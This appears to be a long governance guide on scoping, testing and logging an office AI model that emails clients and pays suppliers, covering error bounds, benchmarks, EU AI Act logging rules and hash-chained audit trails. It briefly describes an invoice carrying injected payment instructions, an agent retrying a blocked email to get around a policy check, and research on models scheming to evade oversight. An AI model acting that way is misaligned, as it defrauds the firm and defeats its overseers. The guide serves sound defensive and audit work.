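| Data | One client folder per task, fixed when the task starts; attachments only from that folder | Structural |
| Recipients | Addresses at the domains on file for that client; full addresses where the domain is a public mail service | Structural |
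| Content | Nothing confidential that the recipient has no right to see | Semantic |
| Payees | The 40 bank accounts on the payee list | Structural |
| Amount | At most €500 per payee per calendar day, including pending payments; no part-payment of a larger invoice | Structural |
| Expiry | All permissions end on 30 June 2027 unless the risk committee renews them | Structural |
| Leaving scope | Hold any action that breaks a structural line and alert the duty manager within 15 minutes; after three holds in a day, suspend the assistant | Structural |
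| Changes | Two managers together may add payees, up to 50; a new model version must first pass the original acceptance test; anything else needs new approval | Structural |

The recipient line catches an email that sends one client's contract to another client, which a firm-wide list of approved domains would miss. The folder determines both the attachments and the permitted domains, so the check only has to compare fields. The recipient line still misses an internal fee note sent to the right client, or a confidential draft sent to the other side's lawyer, whose domain is also on file. If an employee starts the task with the wrong folder, every structural line may pass.

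Public mail services need separate treatment because a rule that allows gmail.com allows everyone with a Gmail address.

The payment cap applies per day because a cap on each payment would allow ten payments of €500 to the same supplier in one afternoon. The ban on part-payments stops the assistant from settling a €900 invoice in two instalments on successive days, but an auditor can check this only if the payment record includes the invoice number and total. Even with these limits, the assistant could pay €500 to each of 40 payees in a day, a total of €20,000. If managers use their power to add ten payees, the total rises to €25,000. A firm that could not bear that loss should add a limit on the daily total.

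The payee list contains account numbers because names are easy to imitate. If a fraudster writes to say that a supplier has changed banks, the assistant cannot pay the new account unless two managers add it to the list. If they do, the payment will comply with the scope but still go to the fraudster. A structural check shows that a payment matched the list, but someone has to separately check that the list is right.

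The two semantic lines are worth keeping because they show staff the purpose of the other limits and give a reviewer grounds to object to an email that passed every field comparison. But software cannot reliably detect when the assistant has broken them, so the out-of-scope procedure starts only after a person or an imperfect filter catches the violation. A reviewer should therefore ask who reads the emails and how many emails they read.

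### How scope limits go wrong

**The purpose is too broad to violate.** The provider's original sentence has this fault, because an auditor could read a year of emails without finding one that clearly fell outside "client correspondence". Drafters can test whether a line limits anything by trying to write down one plausible action that would breach it.

**Someone adds a tool after approval.** Suppose the provider's next update lets the assistant create links to shared files. Anyone with a link can open the document, but a rule about email recipients does not apply because the assistant has sent no email. The scope above prevents this by allowing only the listed tools and requiring new approval for additions. Zhao and colleagues would check that the running system is still the approved one by comparing the identifiers in its run records for the model, the tool definitions and the controls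 with those in force. A document about the model alone would not reveal the new tool.

**Staff use a general-purpose model for an unlisted task.** An employee saves five job applications in a client's folder and asks the assistant to rank them. The assistant reads one folder and uses an approved tool, so it breaks no structural line. Only the purpose line forbids the task, which may be a step toward the firm becoming the provider of a high-risk system. It would help to keep applications out of folders the assistant can open and to make staff choose each task from a fixed list, though an employee can choose the wrong entry.

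**The limit exists only in the model's instructions.** The provider writes "never pay an account that is not on the list" in the system prompt and reports that the assistant has a payee limit. The model processes that sentence along with the rest of its input, which may include an invoice with instructions to pay a new account. The limit then depends on the model, which is the unreliable component it was supposed to constrain.

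Instructions are still useful because they can reduce how often the model attempts a forbidden action. A reviewer can check whether the payment cap is also enforced outside the model by asking the provider to submit a €501 payment to the payment tool in a test account, without involving the model. If the payment goes through, the cap was only an instruction.

### The cost of a narrow scope

Firms buy general-purpose systems partly because nobody can list in advance everything that staff will need. Under the one-page scope, the assistant cannot pay a new plumber, write to an accountant the client hired yesterday, or compare leases in two folders. If one in ten of its 2,500 monthly emails and payments falls outside the limits, staff must handle 250 themselves. Some may use an unapproved chatbot instead, and the firm would then lose both the benefit of the assistant and the protection of the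 scope.

The usual approach is to start with a narrow scope and widen it as evidence accumulates. Regulators did this with cars in 2022, when they amended UN Regulation No. 157 to allow automated driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the original limit. The firm could plan to raise its daily cap from €500 to €1,000 after three months without a wrong payment. At 500 payments a month, if staff checked all 1,500 and found no errors, and errors occur independently, the firm could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 0.2%. That would still allow up to one wrong payment a month on average.

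This evidence covers only what the assistant was allowed to do. A clean record of small payments to 40 familiar suppliers is weak evidence of how it would handle large invoices from strangers, where fraud may be more common. To learn about those cases, the firm can let the assistant draft payments and emails outside its scope, which still saves staff some work, while a person decides whether to send them. The firm can then record how often that person corrects the drafts. The correction rate may make the assistant look more reliable than it is, because busy people approve drafts they have barely read, so someone else should recheck a sample.

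Some tasks are too rare for a firm ever to collect much evidence about them, so a person will have to keep making those decisions. The firm also needs a rule for narrowing the scope again. If a new model version fails the acceptance test after the provider has withdrawn the old one, the assistant can go back to preparing drafts until the provider fixes the problem.

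## Testing evidence to ask for before deployment

A provider that runs the firm's assistant on 100 sample emails without an error has shown very little. An assistant with the 2% error rate assumed in the example would still pass this test about 13% of the time. A reviewer who receives a clean result has to work out how high a failure rate it rules out, which depends mostly on the number of tests.

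### What a clean result shows

If a system fails at rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 300 tests with no failures support a claim of "under 1%", and about 3,000 support "under 0.1%".

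The 95% confidence level means that a system with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests at most one time in 20. The true rate may be far below 1%.

A single failure increases the number of tests needed to support the claim. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 because the calculation has to allow for either no failures or one, so "under 0.1%" takes about 4,700 tests. With two failures it takes about 6,300. Even a system that meets the target may need these extra tests. One that fails once in 2,000 cases is comfortably under 0.1%, but it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure.

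The provider should therefore fix the number of tests beforehand and report every run. At a true failure rate of 1%, a provider that runs 14 batches of 300 tests has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one batch with no failures to show a customer. If the provider repairs a fault found in testing, it has changed the system and has to start the count again.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, come from real use, and cover the system that the firm will run. Suppose the provider takes 30 emails and rewords each one 100 times. If the assistant handles all the versions of an email alike, the provider has in effect run only 30 tests, which support no more than "under 10%". A random sample of the firm's own past emails would be better than a provider's demonstration set, which may leave out the two clients with nearly identical names. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue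 in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence expires when the model, the document collection or the tools change, and that the affected parts then need retesting.

Someone also has to notice each failure. If the person checking the emails spots only half of the wrong attachments, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support a claimed failure rate of "under 0.2%" at best. Checking 3,000 emails at two minutes each also takes 100 hours.

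### Errors over many steps

Test results for single steps can make a long task look safer than it is. If the assistant makes an error in 2% of steps, and errors are independent, about a third of 20-step tasks will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%). For 95% of these tasks to be free of errors, the provider would have to cut the error rate to about 0.26% per step.

The estimate that a third of tasks are affected assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, the share may be far lower, and if no two errors fall in the same task, it rises to 40%. The assistant also corrects some errors itself, such as opening the wrong folder. A reviewer should ask for results on whole tasks, which don't depend on the independence assumption.

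The same assumption can make a system in which one model checks another look more reliable than it is. Multiplying two small miss rates gives a much smaller one, but Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. They advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently. The provider should test the model and its checker as a pair.

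### Failures too rare to find by testing

American aviation authorities aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this target as an example for AI. By the rule of three, testing for it would take three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side. That would help if the programs failed independently, but confirming independence at such low failure rates would require the same impossible amount of testing.

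In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an assessor knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Other evidence, such as careful development, helps, but they doubted that it could justify confidence in failure-free running times several orders of magnitude longer.

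American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would have to drive autonomous cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, and the software would change many times in that time.

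The same limit applies even to an office assistant. Showing that it will send a client's whole folder to a newspaper less than once in a million emails would take three million tests without a failure, equivalent to 125 years of the firm's correspondence. No provider can supply this evidence, so requiring it would either effectively ban the assistant or encourage providers to make up results.

Targeted tests are more informative than random ones. Pan and colleagues point out that random tests may seldom reach the conditions that carry most of the risk, and recommend concentrating on those conditions, for example by corrupting inputs or making tools fail. The provider could send the assistant 300 forged invoices. If it tried to pay six of them, and one in 1,000 of the invoices the firm receives were forged, the firm could expect about one such attempt per 50,000 invoices. But the one-in-1,000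 rate is unreliable, because fraudsters decide how many forgeries to send and will send more of whatever works.

When no feasible test can rule out a severe failure, the reviewer has to rely on limits to what the system can do. The €500 daily cap limits the loss per payee however often the model errs, as long as software outside the model enforces it. Email has no equivalent cap, because one message can disclose everything in a folder.

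### Average accuracy and repeatability

Benchmarks usually measure the share of tasks that an agent completes. A firm that runs the same kind of task every day also needs to know whether the agent will keep succeeding at it.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline service tasks, in which the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times. If p is the share of successful attempts, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². The score is 0.36 when the agent succeeds four times out of five, and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so reviewers have to read it alongside accuracy.

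They also reworded the requests, injected faults into the tools, and asked the agents how confident they were. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the general tasks. Recent models estimated their chances of being right more accurately and broke fewer rules. The most common violation in the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which is worrying for an assistant that pays suppliers. The study covers two benchmarks with one software setup each, uses a language model to judge violations, and doesn't include models released since mid-2026.

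Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, report a simpler measurement of three versions of GPT-5.6. Each version attempted 87 command-line tasks twice. The strongest solved 64.4% of the tasks both times, although its average success rate works out to about 75%. The weakest solved 50.6% both times. Each version solved between 16 and 19 tasks on only one of the two attempts.

They then added a wrapper that detects situations that preceded earlier failures and either gives the model a short instruction or blocks the command. With it, the strongest version solved 73.6% of tasks both times. To check whether the instructions themselves helped, they ran the middle version on 14 relevant tasks with a sham wrapper, which interrupted at the same moments but gave generic advice. The model succeeded in 61% of attempts with the real wrapper and 36% with the sham. The 95% interval for the difference is wide,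 from 7 to 46 percentage points, and Agarwal and Jain were testing their own method. A sham comparison is still worth requesting from anyone selling a wrapper, because a comparison with the bare model can't show whether the gain came from the advice or from interrupting the model at the right moment.

### What a pooled score can hide

Some providers sell scanners that read an agent's configuration and flag permissions it does not need. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools on 1,187 configurations from six sources and scored them by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed problems and false alarms. A scanner that combined five simple rules scored 0.654 overall.

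The scanner's F1 score is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that flags every permission scored 0.601. Such a rule finds every unnecessary permission, so it scores well wherever they are common. If half of all permissions were unnecessary, it would score 0.67. The scanner found 91% of the unnecessary permissions, but its F1 score implies that about half of its flags were wrong.

The results by source, which Zhao and colleagues print in their paper on auditable claims, vary far more than the overall score suggests:

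| Source of configurations | How the researchers decided what was unnecessary | Flag everything | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Language models judged | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Language models judged | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP | Language models judged | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent | Relabelled from tool rosters | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent | Permission unused in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
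| Synthetic | Researchers added it | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 |

If the firm's assistant connects to its tools through MCP, a common protocol for this purpose, the relevant scores are 0.644 for the scanner and 0.654 for flagging everything, so the scanner did slightly worse.

Even the best result is doubtful. In the InjecAgent configurations, the needed permission always comes first, so a rule that looks only at the order finds all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm. It scores 1.000 but would be useless anywhere else. Where two language models agreed on the labels, either model would also automatically catch every problem in the set if tested as a scanner. A buyer should ask who or what produced the labels, and whether the product under test was involved.

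### The safety case and how to attack it

Test results are useful for approval when someone connects them to a claim about the intended use. A safety case does this by breaking the claim into smaller ones and giving the evidence for each. Pan and colleagues call a similar approach a "reliability case" and say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence.

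Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), arguing that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They argued that a model would have to evade oversight and understand its own situation to scheme successfully. They built five tests of the first ability and 11 of the second, and the models they tested did not show worrying levels of either.

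A reviewer can accept every score and still reject the conclusion, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability or harm may be possible with less stealth than the tests require. The external reviewers noted that it was unclear whether "model" included tools and memory, which matters because tools might supply an ability that the model alone lacks. The scores also aren't evidence about the next model, which may pass the tests.

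Statistical evidence of improvement can also be unreliable. Pan and colleagues re-examined 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which test cars from four companies left autonomous mode in California. A standard analysis, which treats the events as independent, suggested that Waymo's rate per mile was falling. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and after the analysis allowed for this, the trend could have been due to chance. The evidence of a decline for Cruise and Pony AI still held after the same correction. The events are old, but reviewers can ask for the same check when a provider reports falling errors.

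For the firm's assistant, the claim might be that fewer than one email in 1,000 goes to the wrong person or carries the wrong attachment. As evidence, the provider offers 3,000 tests with no errors. The reviewer would first ask whether "wrong" includes a correct attachment that contains confidential notes. The reviewer would then ask whether the sample included urgent requests and new clients, and whether the payee list, address check and second reader were switched on. If the provider tested with all three on and the firm plans to switch one off, the evidence no longer applies. Since the model alone gets 2% of emails wrong, the claim is true only if these controls catch more than 95% of its errors, and the provider should be able to show where they caught them.

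### What NIST's drafts ask for

NIST published two relevant drafts in the summer of 2026. The first, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is a proposed standard. It requires information that identifies the model but makes evaluation results optional, so a provider could conform without publishing any test results. A more detailed default profile recommends including the results, along with the objectives and limitations of the tests. Confidence intervals and outside evaluations are optional even in that profile.

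AI 300-1 also covers only datasets and models. Its definition of a model excludes the guardrail classifiers that companies commonly ship with one. Amironesei and Dunietz leave whole systems to future work because they consider documentation practice for systems less mature. A complete set of documents under this draft could therefore omit the assistant's payment cap, payee list and address check. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, has pressed NIST for more guidance on systems, as CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports. The group also wanted providers to disclose any overlap between training and test data, which can inflate scores.

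The second draft, AI 200-2, does address whole systems, including agents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing assessments (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation states its objectives, builds evaluations to suit the context, takes the measurements, and questions the evidence. This is closer to what a reviewer of the assistant needs. But the organisation picks the objectives, so two providers could follow the method and test different things. The reviewer still has to decide which failures matter and set the pass mark.

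Both drafts are voluntary. An earlier draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A buyer can make any of them binding on a provider by contract, but would have to add fields for the tools, permissions and controls to AI 300-1.

### What to request

For the assistant, a reviewer could ask the provider for the following before approval:

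- A written claim that defines failure, gives the maximum rate, and names the use and the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and controls.
- The number of distinct test cases, how the provider chose them, and whether any appeared in training data. At least 300 should come from the firm's own past work.
- All runs on the approved version, including abandoned ones, with the number of tests planned in advance.
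- The count of failures and the 95% upper bound for each type of task, with a description of every severe failure.
- Results for whole tasks, with at least five attempts at each and the share that succeeded every time.
- Results with the wrappers on and off, plus a sham comparison if the provider says that a wrapper improves the model's work.
- Scores for each data source beside a trivial rule such as "flag everything".
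- The name of the person or model that graded the results, and the error rate that a second grader found in a sample.
- Targeted tests with forged invoices, clients with similar names, instructions hidden in documents, and tools that stop responding.
- A list of the changes that cancel the evidence, and the tests the provider will repeat after each.
- For severe failures too rare to test, the limit on the possible damage and the component that enforces it.

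## Deciding what the log must record

In March a client tells the firm that a stranger received her signed lease by email. To answer her, the firm has to find out who received the email, which document was attached, which employee requested it, and whether the recipient was listed on her file when it was sent. The log needs at least one field for each question. If the provider keeps only what its software records by default, the log may hold thousands of entries on response times and no record of who received an email.

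*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes this mismatch in the agent artefacts it reviews. Many keep detailed traces that help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks. But a tool history may record that a message went out without showing which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message, or who can retract it.

Someone writing a requirement can avoid this by starting from each limit in the scope and listing what a reviewer would need to check it. Checking the payee limit requires the account number and the payee list in force at the time. Checking the daily cap requires the amount, the date and the payee's other payments that day. This method only covers questions that somebody thought of. A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), warns that developers cannot fully know what matters until the system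 is running, so the firm should revise its list of fields after any complaint it could not settle from the log.

### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues break an audit verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with the rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record. Each part depends on a different property of the evidence, and each property can fail while the others hold.

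If an agent queries a database and the log records the call but not the query or the data returned, nobody can reconstruct the action from the log. This is a failure of *action recoverability*, which Nian and colleagues measure with two scores: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the average share of necessary fields that are preserved for those actions. A log can score 100% on the first and close to zero on the second.

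*Lifecycle coverage* fails when the log records the last step but not the steps that led to it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log records only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the check. A log with no blocked attempts is also ambiguous, because the software may have failed to record them. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

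*Policy checkability* fails when the log lacks a field that the rule depends on. If a firm requires approval before a payment but the log doesn't record when approval was given, an auditor can see that both events happened but not which came first.

*Responsibility attribution* fails when the log names only the last agent to act. For example, one agent may pass a task to a second, which uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data, while the log names only the second agent. The firm would have the same problem if its log named the assistant but not the employee who made the request.

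Finally, *evidence integrity* fails when someone can alter an entry without leaving a trace. Hash chains, signatures and independent records can help expose such changes. Without evidence integrity, the other four properties are of little use, because whoever caused the breach may have changed the recipient's address in the log afterwards.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues prove that if a structural rule requires a field, and that field is missing from the records of every step that could supply it, the rule is undecidable from the log. They call this "not a deep result, but a consequential one". The proof follows almost directly from the definition, since a rule is decidable only if the log contains all its required fields.

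Suppose the firm's log stores 25 fields for each of the 500 monthly payments, including the payee's name, the amount and the invoice number, but not the account number. Because the scope lists accounts, an auditor cannot tell whether any of the payments obeyed the payee line. Adding another 25 fields would help only if one of them was the account number.

When a log lacks a field, an auditor may still be able to find some violations but be unable to confirm that there were none. Suppose a system may pay at most €500 a day to any one account, and its log omits account numbers. A single payment of €900 breaks the cap whoever received it, so the auditor can find that violation. But if the log shows two payments of €300 on the same day, the auditor cannot rule out that both went to the same account and exceeded the cap.

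Other records may also supply details missing from the log. The firm's bank statement should show the account numbers, and its mail server may still have a record of the recipients. Neither is likely to show which client folder the assistant had open or what the employee asked for.

Explaining why the assistant made a mistake takes much more than one extra field. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) tested two ways of tracing causes on a simulated four-step chain in which one retrieval step was decisive and two steps had no effect. Rerunning the chain with fresh randomness gave the decisive step and one of the steps with no effect the same apparent effect every time. Reusing the original randomness separated them on most runs, but on about one run in ten the decisive step also appeared to have no effect. Mahale therefore wants providers to record the randomness behind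 each choice. Although the chain is a toy, the results suggest that requirements should not rely on an ordinary log for causal explanations.

### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the AI Act's rule that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
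- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

The Act requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose, but it does not define traceability. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 does not specify which fields to log or in what format, and it does not mention protecting entries from later changes. If a hiring tool logs only errors and daily totals instead of every applicant's score, an authority has to judge whether that log serves the three purposes.

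Article 12 sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. The log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The system does not have to log inputs that produced no match. This protects passers-by, but it prevents an auditor from using the minimum log to find out how often the system missed someone on the list.

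Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, 2026). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. Each duty covers only the logs that party controls, so the contract between provider and deployer should settle who controls them.

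Secondary sources on these articles are not always reliable. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), published after the 2026 amendment, correctly tests retention against the six-month minimum in Article 19. But it also treats six fields as mandatory, including an operator's ID, although Article 12 contains no such list.

Six months can be too short a time to keep a log. A client who discovers in October that her lease went astray in March may find that the firm has lawfully deleted the log.

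The logging duties start with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 and August 2028. Mahale points out that Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, has applied since August 2026. Until the logging duties start, a person may be able to demand an explanation from a company that had no duty under the Act to keep the records that would support it. The scope of the right in the meantime is debatable, because the Union also postponed the classification rules.

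### Draft standards and guidance

Two draft standards would fill some of the gaps in Article 12. The international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 24970, and the European body CEN is preparing prEN 18229-1, which refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft. It is unclear whether ISO had published it by December 2026. CEN sent its draft to members for comment in May and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. When the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but following a draft does not create that presumption.

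The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the provider to explain and justify how it chooses which events to log, how accurate its timestamps are, and how privacy limits the log. The provider must also specify how the system handles failures, such as running out of log memory. A reviewer should read that specification closely, because when memory runs out the assistant could either stop sending emails or keep sending them without a record.

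According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the information the draft requires includes error codes, retries, fallbacks and escalations. A log built around errors would miss many of the assistant's 40 bad emails, because a mail server reports success when it delivers a lease to the wrong person. The draft also lists user requests and their outcomes as triggers for logging, which should catch more of these emails.

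CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability of a provider or authority to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The log therefore needs version numbers and enough detail to compare each use with that purpose. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute that harm, which may take longer than six months. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a missing approval would qualify.

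In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises firms to go through their risk measures one by one and decide whether each needs a record as evidence. For each record, the firm should define the purpose, scope, fields and person responsible. In one example, an insulin system records each dose and the patient's glucose level before and after it. Nobody could tell whether the dose was right without the earlier reading.

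AESIA also lists common fields, such as the model version and processor use, but not the recipient or approver of an action. The *OWASP AI Security Verification Standard*, from a software security organisation, comes closer to what the firm needs. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes it, the log should record the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome.

Two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, specifically address AI agents. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. That draft expired in November under its own terms. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a detailed format and requires the software to record a refusal before the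 action would have run, because a later entry cannot prove that a check stopped the action.

Neither draft has legal force, and following one may not be enough. Sharif's draft requires the agent's software version but makes the model's name optional, so a log could conform to it without showing whether the firm's rule on model versions was followed. The draft also wrongly says that Article 12 requires logging to follow recognised standards.

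### A log entry for one email

The entry below records an email that the assistant sent correctly on the second attempt. All the details are invented. The last column refers to the lines of the one-page scope.

| Field | Entry | Rule it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Record and task | Record 18204, task 7731 | None alone; links the email to the rest of the task |
| Times | Gate decision on 9 March 2027 at 10:02:14 UTC; server reply at 10:02:15 | Expiry; also shows that the check came first |
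| Versions | Assistant 4.2, model 2027-01, tool list 7, scope 3 | System; Changes, together with the approval and test records |
| Employee | Staff number 114, on access list 22 | Users |
| Request | "Send the signed lease to the client's lawyer" | Purpose, once a person reads it |
| Tool | Send an email | Tools |
| Client folder | 0392, fixed at 10:01:40 | Data |
| Attachment | File 17 from folder 0392, with its hash | Data; Content, once a person reads it |
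| Recipients | anna@ortega-law.example; no copies or blind copies | Recipients |
| Domains on file | Version 12 of the client's list: ortega-law.example | Recipients |
| Message text | Link to the mail archive, with a hash | Content, once a person reads it |
| Earlier attempts | One, held at 10:01:52 because the domain was not on file | Leaving scope |
| Alert | To the duty manager at 10:01:53; first hold that day | Leaving scope |
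| Human approval | None; scope 3 requires none | None; shows that no approval is missing |
| Gate decision | Allowed; no structural line broken | Leaving scope |
| Result | Server accepted message 5531 | None alone; shows that the email left the firm |

It is easy to forget to log the version of the client's domain list. If an employee adds the stranger's domain to the file after the complaint, an auditor who uses the current list will conclude that the email complied. Article 12 addresses a similar problem by requiring biometric systems to log their reference database.

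Entries that read "none" also matter, because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the email or that the software lost the approval. For the payee and amount lines, which do not apply to emails, a payment entry needs the account number, the list version, the amount, the invoice number and total, and the payee's other payments that day, including pending ones.

These fields prove a violation if the lease went to an address outside the client's file. But if it went to the other side's lawyer, whose domain is on file, the email passes every structural check, and someone has to read the request, the message and the attachment to decide whether the assistant disclosed something it should not have.

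### What the people did

Even a complete entry like this one records little about how people and the assistant worked together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that system logs are insufficient under Article 12 when people and high-risk AI work together. It observes that many serious failures come from confused roles or weak oversight rather than a single bad output.

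The paper proposes logging six more kinds of information: transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual role, points of human oversight, attempts to repair misunderstandings, signs of what an answer was based on, and who was responsible for the final decision. It applies the idea to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot.

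Suppose the firm makes a clerk approve each payment, and she approves 50 in two minutes. An ordinary log would record 50 valid approvals. A log of the interaction could also record what appeared on her screen, whether she opened the invoices and how often she rejected a payment. A reviewer could then see that the approvals offered little protection, even though the firm followed the structural rule.

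The legal argument goes further than the text of Article 12, which requires the names of human verifiers only for biometric identification. Some of the extra fields also need human judgement. Software can record when the clerk opened an invoice, but someone has to decide whether the assistant's "actual role" had changed from adviser to decision-maker. The firm could sensibly start by recording the time, the documents opened and the decision.

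### Privacy and other costs

The fields that make the log useful also make it sensitive for staff as well as clients, because it shows what employee 114 asked for throughout the day. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions, private records and credentials to developers and auditors who do not need them. It recommends limits on purpose, access and retention, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

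The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what its purpose requires, also supports this approach. The firm can keep structural fields in the log and leave message texts in the mail archive, where fewer people can read them. It can also delete the texts earlier, though after that nobody will be able to check the semantic rules.

Sharif goes further and stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the content. A reader can use a hash to confirm that a surviving copy of the lease is the file the assistant sent, but not to learn what the lease contained. Hashing also protects email addresses poorly, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match.

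The firm should keep a separate record of staff access to the log. AESIA recommends logging who opened the records, when, from where and with what level of permission. It also wants someone to authorise and document each deletion, and forbids deletion while the records are part of a legal process. The firm should state separately whether managers may use the log to assess employees, since that is a different purpose from investigating a misdirected email.

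The log needs little storage. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per record, so two records for each of the firm's 2,500 emails and payments would take at most 320 megabytes a month, not counting the archived messages. Setting up the system takes more effort. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports that one company spent about 32 person-hours installing an open-source logging tool. The log identified the customer organisation but not the individual user. Identifying users would have meant changing the login system and could have conflicted with privacy.

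### Evidence about existing agents

Nian and colleagues also looked for signs of how well existing agents meet these conditions. They used Agent Audit, their own program for finding security weaknesses in code, to scan six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it.

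These numbers are only indirect evidence about logging. The scan looked for security flaws and did not measure whether an auditor could reconstruct an action. A project can log everything or nothing, whether or not it validates its inputs. Nian and colleagues argue plausibly that insecure systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they acknowledge that the findings are a proxy.

The count is also uncertain, because only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions. The scan left out commercial products, which may keep better records.

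A reviewer can test the firm's log. The provider runs 20 emails and payments in a test account, including some that the gate should hold, and gives the log to someone who did not watch. That person tries to decide each structural line of the scope from the log. If the log omits the client folder, they can decide only eight of the ten lines. Nian and colleagues would score this log at 80% but don't say what score is sufficient. The client's complaint depends on the two lines that can't be decided, which cover data and recipients.

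## Making sure the log is complete and true

A log can contain every required field and still be wrong. After the client complains about her lease, an administrator could damage the log's integrity by replacing the stranger's address with her lawyer's. The log could also be incomplete, with no record of the email, if the assistant's software crashed after sending it but before writing the entry. Vendors often offer signed, tamper-evident logs as audit trails, but their cryptography only exposes changes made after the software wrote an entry.

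### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

The hash function that fingerprints an attachment can do the same for a log entry, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Suppose a log has 500 entries and entry 2 records the email to the stranger. If someone changes the address in entry 2, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches the stored one. They can replace the stored fingerprint, but then entry 3 fails to match, and so on up to entry 500. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

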